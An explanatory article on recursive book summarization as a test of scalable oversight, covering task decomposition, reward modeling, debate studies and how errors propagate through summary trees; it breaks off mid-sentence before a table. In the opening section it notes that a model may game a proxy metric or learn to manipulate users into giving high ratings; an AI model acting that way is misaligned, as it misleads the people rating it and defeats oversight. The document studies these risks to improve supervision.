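# Whole-book summaries and questions as tests of recursive task decomposition

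## Why whole books stand in for tasks that people cannot check

Whole-book summarization tests how well people can supervise an AI system on a task too large for them to check directly. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) summarizes short passages of a novel, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. The people who train the model see only one small step at a time. People who have read the whole book then rate the final summary. A good rating is some evidence that many small checks can replace one large check that the trainers had no time to do.

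OpenAI ran the first large experiment of this kind. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) gives the reason for it: as models take on more complex work, people find it harder to make an informed judgment of the results, and they miss subtle faults.

### Where the training signal comes from

To train a model on a task, researchers need a training signal, some measure of which outputs are better. In a video game, the score provides this signal. For most useful work, people have to provide it, either by writing examples of good output or by picking the better of two outputs.

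Reinforcement learning from human preferences uses such comparisons. People compare many pairs of outputs, and researchers use their choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer and can therefore score any new output. The original model then produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People don't have to rate every output, because the reward model can score far more of them than people could look at.

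In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based this approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They allowed exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, though asking for an explanation along with the answer usually makes checking easier again.

Some work is too hard for people to judge, even when judging it is easier than producing it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, give the example of a summary of an entire sub-field of science, which would take expertise and a huge amount of time to judge. Researchers could instead use something easier to measure, such as how often the summary's words relate to the topic, but a model trained hard on such a measure tends to improve its score without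 necessarily writing better summaries. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, warn that a system rewarded for reported user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

This problem is called scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, where the constraint is people's time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) meant the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, where the constraint is people's ability. The difference matters for books because a novel takes up a lot of people's time but hardly tests their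 ability, and the main dispute over book experiments stems from this.

### Splitting a task until a person can check the pieces

Task decomposition is one way to handle tasks that people cannot check. A person or a program breaks a task into simpler subtasks whose answers would help someone do or judge the whole, and can then split those subtasks again. In an example from Wu and colleagues, writing a report on climate change interventions leads to the subtask of listing the most promising ones, which leads to questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. That question is small enough for one person to research, or at least to judge someone else's answer.

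Two proposals from 2018 turn this idea into a way of training models. In iterated amplification, introduced by Christiano and colleagues, a person works with several copies of the model being trained. The person breaks a question into useful subquestions, gives each one to a copy, and uses the copies' answers to answer the original question. The person H and the copies of the model X together form a system called Amplify^H(X). Researchers train X to produce the combined system's answer by itself, then repeat the process with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so the person has to answer without its help. Once X has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer, and so on. The combined system only has to do slightly better than X alone for X to learn from it.

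The scheme also covers long texts, and Christiano and colleagues give the example of a question about a hundred-page design document. A person looks at small parts of the document as needed and splits the question until each piece depends on an isolated fact. In 2018 this was still a hope, because the experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, and a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person. The model X learned these problems almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say this gives no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

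In recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, people train a model on a narrow task with their ratings, then use it to help them rate the next model, which has a broader task. Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Rating each attempt means reading a whole novel, so assistant models summarize the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop, and a person uses these notes to give a rating. Each assistant's job is simpler than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants with ordinary ratings. Together, the assistants have to cover everything that matters, since training can push any quality they don't examine in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes in the assistants grow into larger ones in the models they help to train.

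Wu and colleagues describe their 2021 book experiment as iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and also as a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher-level ones. A simple program cuts the text into chunks, so neither the model nor any person has to work out how to divide the task. This removes a hard part of the original proposals, which deal with questions nobody has divided in advance.

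### Why novels

To judge a summary of a novel properly, someone has to read the novel, which takes many hours. Training requires thousands of judgments, and researchers cannot pay for a full reading each time. But they can pay people to read a few dozen books after training. The experiment depends on these readings, because they let researchers check a model trained by labelers who had not read the books.

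Bowman and colleagues describe a general design of this sort, called sandwiching, which they take from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model's ability on a task lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end. In the book version, someone who has read the book takes the expert's place and needs no other qualification. Jan Leike pointed out in the 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that any such design has a limit, because at some point there will be nobody better informed left to hire. Book experiments let researchers practice for that point while someone can still supply the answers.

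Judging a summary of fiction takes less expertise than judging a summary of a patient's medical file, which would need a doctor. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, built a set of questions about books and film scripts, and chose stories partly because they are largely self-contained. A competent reader of English can find nearly everything needed to follow a story in its text, including the meaning of invented words such as "muggle" in the Harry Potter novels. However, stories also rely on a large body of unstated knowledge about the world, as *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) points out, and the reader has to supply it.

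Another reason was that Wu and colleagues expected narrative fiction to be the hardest kind of book to summarize. A sentence in a novel usually describes a small action or remark, so a program cannot make a decent summary by extracting the key sentences.

Novels are also long when measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. The stories Kočiský and colleagues collected average about 60,000 tokens, and the longest has about 430,000. The models in the 2021 experiment had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

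### Length is not expertise

The main objection to using books as a stand-in is that a novel is hard to check only because it is long. Almost any literate adult could do it given enough hours, but more time would not let the same person check an argument in quantum chemistry or find a subtle security flaw in a program. A method that works on books may work only because a labeler who reaches the right page can see at once what it says.

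Bowman and colleagues tested both kinds of difficulty in one study. Some participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. Others answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words under a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the whole story. Both groups worked first with an unreliable AI assistant and later without it.

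| Share of correct answers | Exam questions (too little knowledge) | Timed stories (too little time) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant helped with both tasks, but more with the stories. The samples were small, with four people per task and a hundred questions per condition, and participants learned the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not. Their notes are more informative than their scores. With a story, people checked the assistant by asking it for a quotation and looking it up, or by searching the text for an unusual word it had used. With exam questions, they had to cross-examine the assistant and see whether its answers stayed consistent. When they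 knew too little about a subject to check a claim, they sometimes accepted a false one because the assistant stated it confidently. Even with stories, participants found that the assistant tended to invent things when a question was open to interpretation, and a good book summary contains a fair amount of interpretation.

Research on debate bears on the same objection. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Like decomposition, debate uses AI help to make a hard question easier to judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested it on nine sets of questions, with weaker language models as judges. When the judge lacked an article that the debaters could read, debate beat the judge's unaided answer. Debate brought little or no gain on the other tasks, which included mathematics, coding and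 logic, and where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less able. Kenton and colleagues call the judge's handicap in earlier hidden-text experiments artificial. A labeler who has not read the novel is in much the same position, because they could read it.

More recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates about scientific and technical subjects that few laypeople know, with no text withheld. The share who picked the true statement out of two rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single AI adviser arguing for one side brought no improvement. AI help can therefore narrow a gap in expertise, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The low starting figure partly reflects the design, in which about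 half the participants began with a false belief about the subject. When weaker language models did the judging, results were mixed, and some judges got worse.

Defenders of book experiments reply that length is itself a large part of the oversight problem. An automated research system may produce more code in a month than anyone will read, even if a competent programmer could follow every step. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on extending human oversight to such volumes of AI output. The reply seems right, but it makes success on books evidence only about large amounts of work that people could check piece by piece. Work they cannot follow at all would need other experiments. Failure on books would probably tell us more, because a method that cannot combine pieces written in plain English is unlikely to do better with technical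 ones.

In 2021, the model had a window of 2,048 tokens, so it needed the book split as much as the people checking its work did. Models in 2026 can take in a whole novel at once, which leaves the person checking as the only party who has not read it. That is closer to the situation scalable oversight is about. Splitting is no longer necessary to produce a summary, so the case for it now rests on how it helps the person checking. Practice at the frontier labs has yet to settle that case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented instance of a lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

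## How a summarization tree is built, trained and tested

The model that Wu and colleagues trained in 2021 summarizes a book by working on one short text at a time. The tasks that lead to the summary of the whole book form a summarization tree, in which each node is a task with its input text and output summary. Leaf tasks, at the bottom of the tree, each summarize a passage of the book itself, and composition tasks, at every level above, each summarize a series of summaries from the level below.

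### Splitting and joining

The program starts with the whole book and keeps splitting it until the pieces are short enough to summarize. In simplified form:

```
summarize(text, depth):
    if text is short enough:
        input = text
    else:
        parts = empty list
        for each chunk of split(text), in reading order:
            add summarize(chunk, depth + 1) to parts
        input = join(parts)
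    summary = model(earlier[depth], input)
    add summary to earlier[depth]
    return summary
```

Calling `summarize(book, 0)` produces the final summary, which has depth 0. A node's depth is the number of levels it is below that summary. Its height is measured upward from the leaf tasks, which have height 0.

The list called `earlier` holds the summaries that the model has already written at each depth. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense without the beginning, so the model gets as many of these summaries as fit along with each new passage. When it summarizes pages 5 and 6, for instance, it also sees the end of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues also tried adding the preceding text itself, but this worked less well because the model's context window had too little room for it.

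Every node is the same kind of task, whether its input is text from the book or summaries written by the model, so one model can do them all. Early on, the researchers trained separate models for height 0 and height 1, but found that a single model for both did better.

The program cuts the book at natural breaks where possible, such as chapter boundaries and blank lines, and a random number determines the exact positions of the cuts. Moving the cuts changed the final summary considerably, even when the model chose its words without randomness. This was useful later, when the researchers wanted several summaries of each book from the same model. It is also a little worrying, because where a chunk ends has nothing to do with the story.

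A typical novel gives a tree with these dimensions:

| Height | Input to each node | Length limit of its summary | Nodes per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf tasks) | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | about 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from height 0 | 192 tokens | about 20 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens | a few |
| 3 (usually the final summary) | 2 to 8 summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

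Each step shrinks the text by a factor of roughly five to ten, and a novel of 100,000 words ends up as a summary of about 150 words. Very long books occasionally need a fourth level or more. The researchers raised the limit on summary length from 192 to 384 tokens partway through the project, but most summaries stayed closer to 192.

Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives word counts for one real tree. The model condensed the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* into 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into seven summaries totaling 692 words, and then into a final summary of 116 words. The play is about a quarter as long as an average book in the training set, so its tree stops at height 2.

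Keeping the whole tree lets a reader trace a doubtful statement in the final summary back to the book. The reader finds the summary one level down that the statement came from, then follows that branch to a passage of a few hundred words. Wu and colleagues say this works for relatively isolated facts. But a statement about how a character changes over the book has no single branch to follow.

### Training on one node at a time

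Training started from two sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). The training books came from GPT-3's training data. They were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words. Labelers, who were paid to write or compare summaries, skipped any books that did not tell a story. They did not need to have read the books they worked on.

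Wu and colleagues took their training method from work on much shorter texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People preferred the summaries from one model, trained on human comparisons of summaries, to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

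To collect training data from a book, the researchers first pick a node in its summarization tree. If the node is a composition task, they run their best current model on all the nodes below it to produce its input. A labeler then provides either a demonstration or a comparison. For a demonstration, the labeler writes a summary of the input, and the model learns to imitate it, which is called behavioral cloning. For a comparison, the model writes two summaries and the labeler picks the better one.

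The labelers had guidelines for judging which summary was better. A summary should include what matters most and leave out what does not (coverage), and everything in it should be true to the input (faithfulness, which Wu and colleagues call accuracy). It should also make sense to someone who has not seen the input. Higher up the tree, labelers could give credit for describing larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. They also had to imagine that each summary had been limited to exactly the number of words it used, and ask which one had used its words better, so that a model could not earn higher ratings just by writing more.

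All of these were local judgments, which rate a node's summary only against that node's direct input. A labeler comparing two summaries at height 1 read the dozen or so leaf summaries they were based on, not the original pages of the novel. If one of those leaf summaries was wrong, a height-1 summary that repeated the mistake still counted as accurate.

The comparisons train the reward model, which gives each summary a score r. The gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a labeler prefers summary A to summary B:

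P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 73%, and with a three-point lead it is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these predictions to the labelers' choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Wu and colleagues set it at the average score of the human demonstrations.

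In reinforcement learning, the reward for a summary is this score minus a penalty for straying from the model's starting point:

R = r(summary) − β · log(p_now(summary) / p_start(summary))

Here p_start is the probability the model gave this summary before reinforcement learning began, p_now is the probability it gives now, and β, which was 0.02 in most runs, sets the weight of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from settling on a single way of writing, and it stops the summaries from becoming too unlike those the reward model has learned to score.

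Loss of variety was a problem in the book project. At one point the model very often began its summaries with "[X] reflects". The researchers therefore started each round of reinforcement learning from the latest model trained by imitation, rather than from one produced by an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

Comparing summaries was a better use of labelers' time than writing them, at least once they had written enough demonstrations. Reading a leaf passage took about two and a half minutes, and writing a summary took another four. A comparison took less than two minutes, including reading, because labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage in pairs. Wu and colleagues tested the two kinds of training data using the smaller model and leaf tasks only. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations.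 With 10,000 of each, it did clearly better than a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. By then, additional demonstrations were improving the model less and less, while comparisons still helped.

### From the first leaves to the full tree

Composition tasks are harder to train on than leaf tasks because their input is model-written text. Each round of training changes how the model writes, so the higher nodes then receive inputs unlike those the model trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. The shift is worse later in the book, where the model also depends on more of its own earlier summaries, and worse still near the top of the tree. They did not measure the effect systematically, but they noticed that further training on leaf tasks generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1.

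They therefore trained in three stages, beginning where the inputs were most reliable:

- **First leaves.** The model practiced on the 10 to 13 leaf tasks that feed the first height-1 task. These cover roughly the first 5,000 words of a book.
- **First subtree.** The researchers added the height-1 task that joins those leaf summaries.
- **Full tree.** The model practiced on nodes from anywhere in the tree. The researchers picked a depth at random and then a node at that depth, so the few tasks near the top came up far more often than their number would suggest.

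The researchers moved to the next stage whenever the summaries seemed good enough, and they describe these decisions as ad hoc. The third stage improved the results little, since models trained only on the first subtree did about as well on whole books.

Each node was a separate reinforcement learning episode, meaning an attempt that ends in a reward. The model would summarize several neighboring chunks in a row and then summarize the joined results, but the reward for this later summary did not affect training on the earlier ones. Suppose a leaf summary leaves out a small detail that the ending of the book depends on. The final summary suffers, but training corrects the leaf summary only if the reward model, which learned from people who saw only such short passages, already counts the detail as important. Wu and colleagues chose this arrangement because they had ratings for single nodes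 but none for whole trees.

In hindsight, the team thought the leaf passages should have been shorter. The reward model had more trouble with 600-token passages than the earlier one had with Reddit posts, and with shorter passages they might have seen progress much sooner.

### The test on 40 books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose books that could not have been in GPT-3's training data: the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to the book-review site Goodreads. Thirty-four were fiction, including fantasy, romance and many thrillers. The other six included Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*.

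For each book, two labelers read the full text and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a Likert scale from 1 to 7, giving an overall score and separate scores for accuracy, coverage, coherence and abstraction. These ratings served as the ground truth for evaluating the models' work. Because the labelers had read the whole book, they could catch mistakes that no local judgment would have revealed.

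The researchers tested three versions of each of the two sizes of GPT-3. One version was trained only by imitation, and the other two were also trained with reinforcement learning, one on the first subtree and the other on the full tree. Each version summarized every book three times, with the text split in different places each time. For the imitation models, the researchers tried three levels of randomness in word choice and reported the best result, which, if anything, favors those models.

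Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. OpenAI puts the average human-written summary at about 6, so roughly six of the model's 120 summaries (three for each of 40 books) reached that level. Most of the others got a 4 or less, and the model's average was well below the human one. Readers of the same book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better, so careless rating is unlikely to explain the gap.

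Reinforcement learning improved significantly on imitation for the larger model, but less for the smaller one. Nonfiction did better than fiction. All six nonfiction books were among the eleven whose model summaries had the highest average ratings. This fits the researchers' expectation that novels would be the hardest kind of book to summarize, though six books is a small sample.

To show what the scores mean, Wu and colleagues published a sample summary for each overall rating from 2 to 6. They picked each book at random from those where the larger model, trained by reinforcement learning on the first subtree, had received that rating. The table below therefore doesn't show how common each rating was.

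| Book | Best human summary | Model with reinforcement learning | Model trained by imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| *Transcendent Kingdom* | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| *The Vanishing Half* | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| *Big Summer* | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| *Dear Edward* | 6.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

*In an Instant* is about a girl called Finn, who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. The summary rated 2 gets this premise wrong by having another character, Mo, die in the crash. It also turns Finn's brother Oz into the brother of her sister's boyfriend.

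The summary rated 6 is much better, but it has gaps too. *Dear Edward* alternates between a doomed flight and the later life of Edward, its only survivor. The model's summary covers Edward's story well enough but leaves out nearly everything that happens on the plane. In the summary, Edward also receives a letter from a man named Mark about money left to Edward in Mark's will. According to the human summary, Mark was a passenger on the flight and the money came from Mark's brother. Readers still gave the model's summary 6 for accuracy, so a summary can apparently be rated well overall despite a mistake that checking each statement would catch.

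The imitation model's summary of the same book repeated one sentence about Edward being famous for surviving the crash until it reached its length limit, and readers gave it a 1. Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning may simply have been that it prevented failures like this one.

One clear strength of the test is that the labelers who trained the model and the readers who judged it worked from different information. Labelers compared summaries of short inputs, and the resulting improvement was still there when people who had read the whole book judged the final summary. Proponents of task decomposition had hoped for this, but in 2021 nobody had previously shown it for a task of this size.

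The test doesn't measure how much the tree itself helped or hurt, because every model summary came from a tree. No model read a whole book or learned from ratings of whole-book summaries. Wu and colleagues thought that training a model end to end on books would probably have been infeasible at the time with straightforward methods. The model summaries could therefore have fallen short of human ones because of splitting the book, the limits of GPT-3, or the training. The final summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, which suggests that something goes wrong between the steps.

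### BookSum

Rating summaries of 40 books took 80 full readings, so Wu and colleagues also used a test that needs no human readers. The test uses *BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), a dataset that pairs novels, plays and stories with summaries people had already written. The books are out of copyright and come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The summaries come from archived web pages, many of them study guides. The dataset has 217 titles, some with several summaries, for a total of 405 pairs of a full book and a summary. The books average about 113,000 tokens and the summaries about 1,170. The dataset also includes thousands of pairs for single chapters and paragraphs.

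A program scores a new summary by comparing it with the human-written one. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar the words in the two texts are in meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The final summaries from the tree were far shorter than BookSum's, so Wu and colleagues joined the depth 1 summaries together and submitted those instead. Their larger model scored about 17 on ROUGE-L and 0.18 on BERTScore. The best earlier system, a T5 model trained on BookSum, had scored about 14 and 0.06. An "oracle" that uses the human summary to pick sentences from the book scores 18 on ROUGE-L but only 0.08 on BERTScore.

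These were the best results so far, but the earlier systems were weak. They could not take in long texts either, so Kryściński and colleagues had them summarize each paragraph separately, then joined the summaries with the highest model confidence, without relating one paragraph to another. Because Wu and colleagues submitted depth-1 summaries, the BookSum results also did not test the last composition step. The books are old and well known, so Wu and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-3's training data included BookSum's texts.

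The scores are weak evidence of quality. Kryściński and colleagues warn that counting shared words is a poor way to judge summaries that paraphrase, and they suspect that BERTScore works poorly for long summaries. They hired people to rate the fluency and coherence of book summaries, but not whether the summaries were true to the book or covered what mattered, because the raters would have had to read too much. The readers of the 40 books provide better evidence on those two questions. Wu and colleagues also ran an automatic test in which another model used the summaries to answer questions about stories, and the results were competitive.

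### How far later models have come

The 2021 models are long out of date, and few people used them. The company told VentureBeat in 2021 that it had no plans to release the book model, but it published sample trees and the summaries from the 40-book test.

Researchers can now build a summarization tree without training a model for it. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf model with written instructions for each stage. The model rewrites dialogue as plain narration, summarizes the book in chunks, joins the summaries, and shortens the result repeatedly until it reaches the target length. This raised the best BERTScore on BookSum from 54.4 to 70.7. These scores are not comparable with the 0.18 reported in 2021, because Kim and Kim multiply the score by a hundred, compute it with a different language model and use only 17 test books.

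Many newer models can also summarize a book without a tree. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), for example, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized well-known books from the full text.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) found that people still preferred human summaries to those by five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison used five collections of texts, one of them consisting of very long documents. People ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. They also rated it 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and for faithfulness.

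In 2021, one of the main complaints was that the summaries lacked coherence and often read like a list of events. By 2026, raters found summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent than the human-written ones. The remaining errors have probably become harder to notice, because people who have not read the book have fewer reasons to suspect a mistake in a summary that reads smoothly.

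## What is lost and what goes wrong from level to level

To reach the final summary, a fact from the book has to get through every level of the tree. At each level the model can leave the fact out or get it wrong, and from height 1 upward it works only from its own earlier summaries.

### How much has to go

Take a book of 120,000 tokens, cut into 200 passages, and suppose that every summary in the 2021 tree runs to its length limit:

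| Text | Size | Total tokens | Times shorter than the text below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 200 passages × 600 | 120,000 | |
| Leaf summaries | 200 × 128 | 25,600 | 4.7 |
| Height 1 | 20 × 192 | 3,840 | 6.7 |
| Height 2 | 3 × 384 | 1,152 | 3.3 |
| Final summary | 1 × 384 | 384 | 3.0 |

The final summary is about 312 times shorter than the book and has room for fewer than two tokens per passage, so most passages cannot contribute anything to it. The compression was often greater in practice, because many summaries ran closer to 192 tokens than to 384. A final summary of 192 tokens is 625 times shorter than the book.

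A summary is meant to leave out nearly everything, but it has to keep a few essential facts. Suppose that an essential fact has a 90% chance of surviving each of the four steps, and that the steps are independent. Its chance of reaching the top-level summary is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the model would lose about a third of the essential facts. To get 90% of them into the top-level summary, it would have to keep about 97.4% at every step.

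Independence is a poor assumption for a novel, however. Important facts recur, so they have several chances to reach the final summary. If a fact appears in three passages and each passage's summary has a 50% chance of including it, at least one of the three summaries will include it 87.5% of the time. A fact kept through two levels was probably kept because it matters, so it is more likely to be kept at the third.

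Errors are also correlated. A point that appears three times in a book doesn't get three independent chances of reaching the final summary if the model overlooks the same kind of thing each time. Wu and colleagues report that one model summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. They also describe a harder case, in which resentment between two characters builds up through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The theme is then missing from the lowest-level summaries, however often the book returns to it.

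He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, works out a more general version of the survival calculation. A node that receives b findings keeps each one with probability C · b^−δ. Here C is the chance that a finding survives when it has no competition, and δ sets how quickly that chance falls as more findings compete for space. If N findings enter a tree with k levels, the expected number that reach the top is:

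C^k · N^(1−δ)

The second factor doesn't depend on the tree's shape. Giving each node less to read therefore doesn't reduce the total loss from crowding, because the smaller penalty applies at more levels. Each extra level also multiplies the result by C. The exception is a model that keeps nearly everything up to a certain number of items, since groups of that size can work well. A summary of ten short texts may come close to this for the handful of facts that matter most in a novel.

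The paper estimates C from records of AI research agents. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57% of the time, so on this estimate every added level loses 43% of the findings. The figure is probably too pessimistic for books, since it counts as a loss any useless search result that the agent rightly ignored. The formula also assumes that items are dropped independently, but real summarizers drop related items together, as He notes.

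### Omissions and false statements

A fact omitted from one summary will be missing from the final summary unless it gets there through another branch. A false statement can also persist, because the model has nothing to check it against when it merges summaries, and an evaluator who compares the merged summary only with its inputs won't catch it either.

Shortening removes false statements as well as true ones, so most of the false ones made at the leaves will disappear on the way up. Those that survive will tend to look important. An error about the color of a coat does little harm, but an error about which character died will probably reach the top. The model can also introduce new errors at any level. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which deals with chains of AI agents, distinguishes between steps where unsupported content grows, stays about the same or shrinks.

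Even at a low error rate per node, errors add up over a whole tree. *RAPTOR* (2024) builds trees of summaries to help a model answer questions. In a hand check of 150 nodes from 40 stories, six (4%) contained something the text did not support, usually a minor addition. At that rate, a book tree with 224 nodes would contain about nine faulty summaries. The summaries in that check came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long out of date.

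Newer models still pass errors on in this way. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) examines a 40-chapter story that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with the help of a running summary. Chapter 13 gives Dr. Vale's birth year as 1961. The summary later gives it as "approximately 1963", and by chapter 38 it has become 6 February 1963, which is wrong but more specific than the original. A model acting as judge found 25 contradictions in the last four chapters, mostly in birth dates, ages and personal histories.

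A running summary preserves early facts less well than a tree does, because the model rewrites it many times, whereas a passage in a typical book tree goes through four summaries. *ConCise* (2026) makes the general argument that each rewrite can only lose detail about an earlier fact. This assumes that the text never mentions the fact again, which is often untrue for facts about a novel's main characters but fairly realistic for a date.

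To find out where a false statement came from, researchers need the whole tree of summaries. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) take one claim from the final summary and have a language model look for supporting sentences in the summaries one level down, then in the inputs to those summaries, and so on down to the book. If a height-2 summary supports the claim but nothing below it does, the model probably introduced the error when it wrote that summary. They tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books. They generated the summaries themselves because they found no existing collection that kept all the intermediate ones.

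### How characters get mixed up

Mixing up characters was the top problem that labelers reported in the 2021 summaries. The model attributed actions to the wrong characters and got relationships between characters wrong. It sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or the book's author. Long stretches of dialogue and misread pronouns contributed to these errors, and Wu and colleagues think that joining summaries probably made them worse.

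"She" or "her brother" may be clear within a single passage. But when the model reads a dozen summaries in a row, the nearest woman's name may belong to a different scene, and the model no longer has the sentences that would show who is meant.

The summary of *In an Instant* that readers rated 2 out of 7 merges the narrator, Finn, with her friend Mo. In the summary, Mo dies in the crash instead of Finn, possibly because narrators seldom use their own names. Two paragraphs later, Mo is at a wedding and notices that her mother is standing alone.

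A summary can also present one character as two people. The model's summary of *Transcendent Kingdom* says that Gifty's brother Buzz died of a heroin overdose, then says that Nana becomes addicted to painkillers after a basketball injury and dies of a heroin overdose. They are apparently the same brother under two names, and the composition tasks didn't include the pages that would have connected them.

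*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) also names character relationships as a weak point of summaries made by merging chunks, so the problem was not limited to the 2021 model.

### When a model works from its own summaries

A model can also do badly on error-free input if that input is unlike its training data. In a summarization tree, training itself causes this mismatch. This auto-induced distributional shift led Wu and colleagues to train from the leaves upward.

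Training on the full tree only partly solved the problem. The researchers generated the input trees before each round of reinforcement learning, sometimes with older models. During training, the model wrote new summaries at one level and then merged them, but all the summaries below that level came from the stored tree. When it later summarized a whole book, it used its own new summaries at every level.

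Moving to the higher levels too early also means training on noisier comparisons, because labelers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent. The last large model that the team trained on the full tree got worse ratings at every height than the one before it. The researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug or bad luck, so the move to the full tree is only one possible cause. They suggested generating fresh trees during training but left this to later work.

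An off-the-shelf model that follows written instructions has no tree-specific training to depart from, but reusing its own output can still make the text less accurate. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of models, mainly for translation, and found that longer chains distorted the content more.

### What the gap in ratings shows

Wu and colleagues were not surprised that whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any single task in the tree, since the final summary reflects the errors from every level.

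The gap does show that the output of each task can be judged good even when the final result is poor. The final summary is the output of a composition task, so it can be a fair summary of its input but a bad summary of the book. When that happens, something was already missing or wrong in the input.

The gap between the two kinds of rating does not show that errors grow from level to level, because poor leaf summaries could cause all of it even if every merge above them were perfect. The ratings are also based on different information, and someone who has just finished a novel may be harder to please than someone who has read a dozen short summaries. Testing whether errors compound would mean comparing the summaries at each level with the parts of the book they cover, but the 2021 project had only local judgments below the top of the tree.

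### More context and larger chunks

The 2021 model received some of its earlier summaries along with each new text, which should help it keep track of names. There is little direct evidence that this worked. In an early test, including the earlier summaries lowered the log loss of a model trained by imitation, meaning that the model gave a higher probability to the summaries people had written. The experiment did not compare whole-book ratings with and without the earlier summaries. Including them may also spread mistakes within a level, since a wrong name in one summary becomes part of the context for the next.

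Another way to preserve context is to use larger chunks. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, explain why this helps only up to a point. They treat the quality that remains after splitting a task as a product of three factors:

quality kept = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

The first factor, ρ_task, falls when the answer depends on connections between chunks. The second, ρ_agg, falls when the model merges good partial results badly. The third, ρ_model, falls when the model makes mistakes within a chunk, which happens more often as chunks get longer. Larger chunks therefore raise ρ_task but lower ρ_model.

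They tested this on texts of 128,000 tokens, with one model summarizing each chunk and another merging all the results in a single step. The table gives the ROUGE scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

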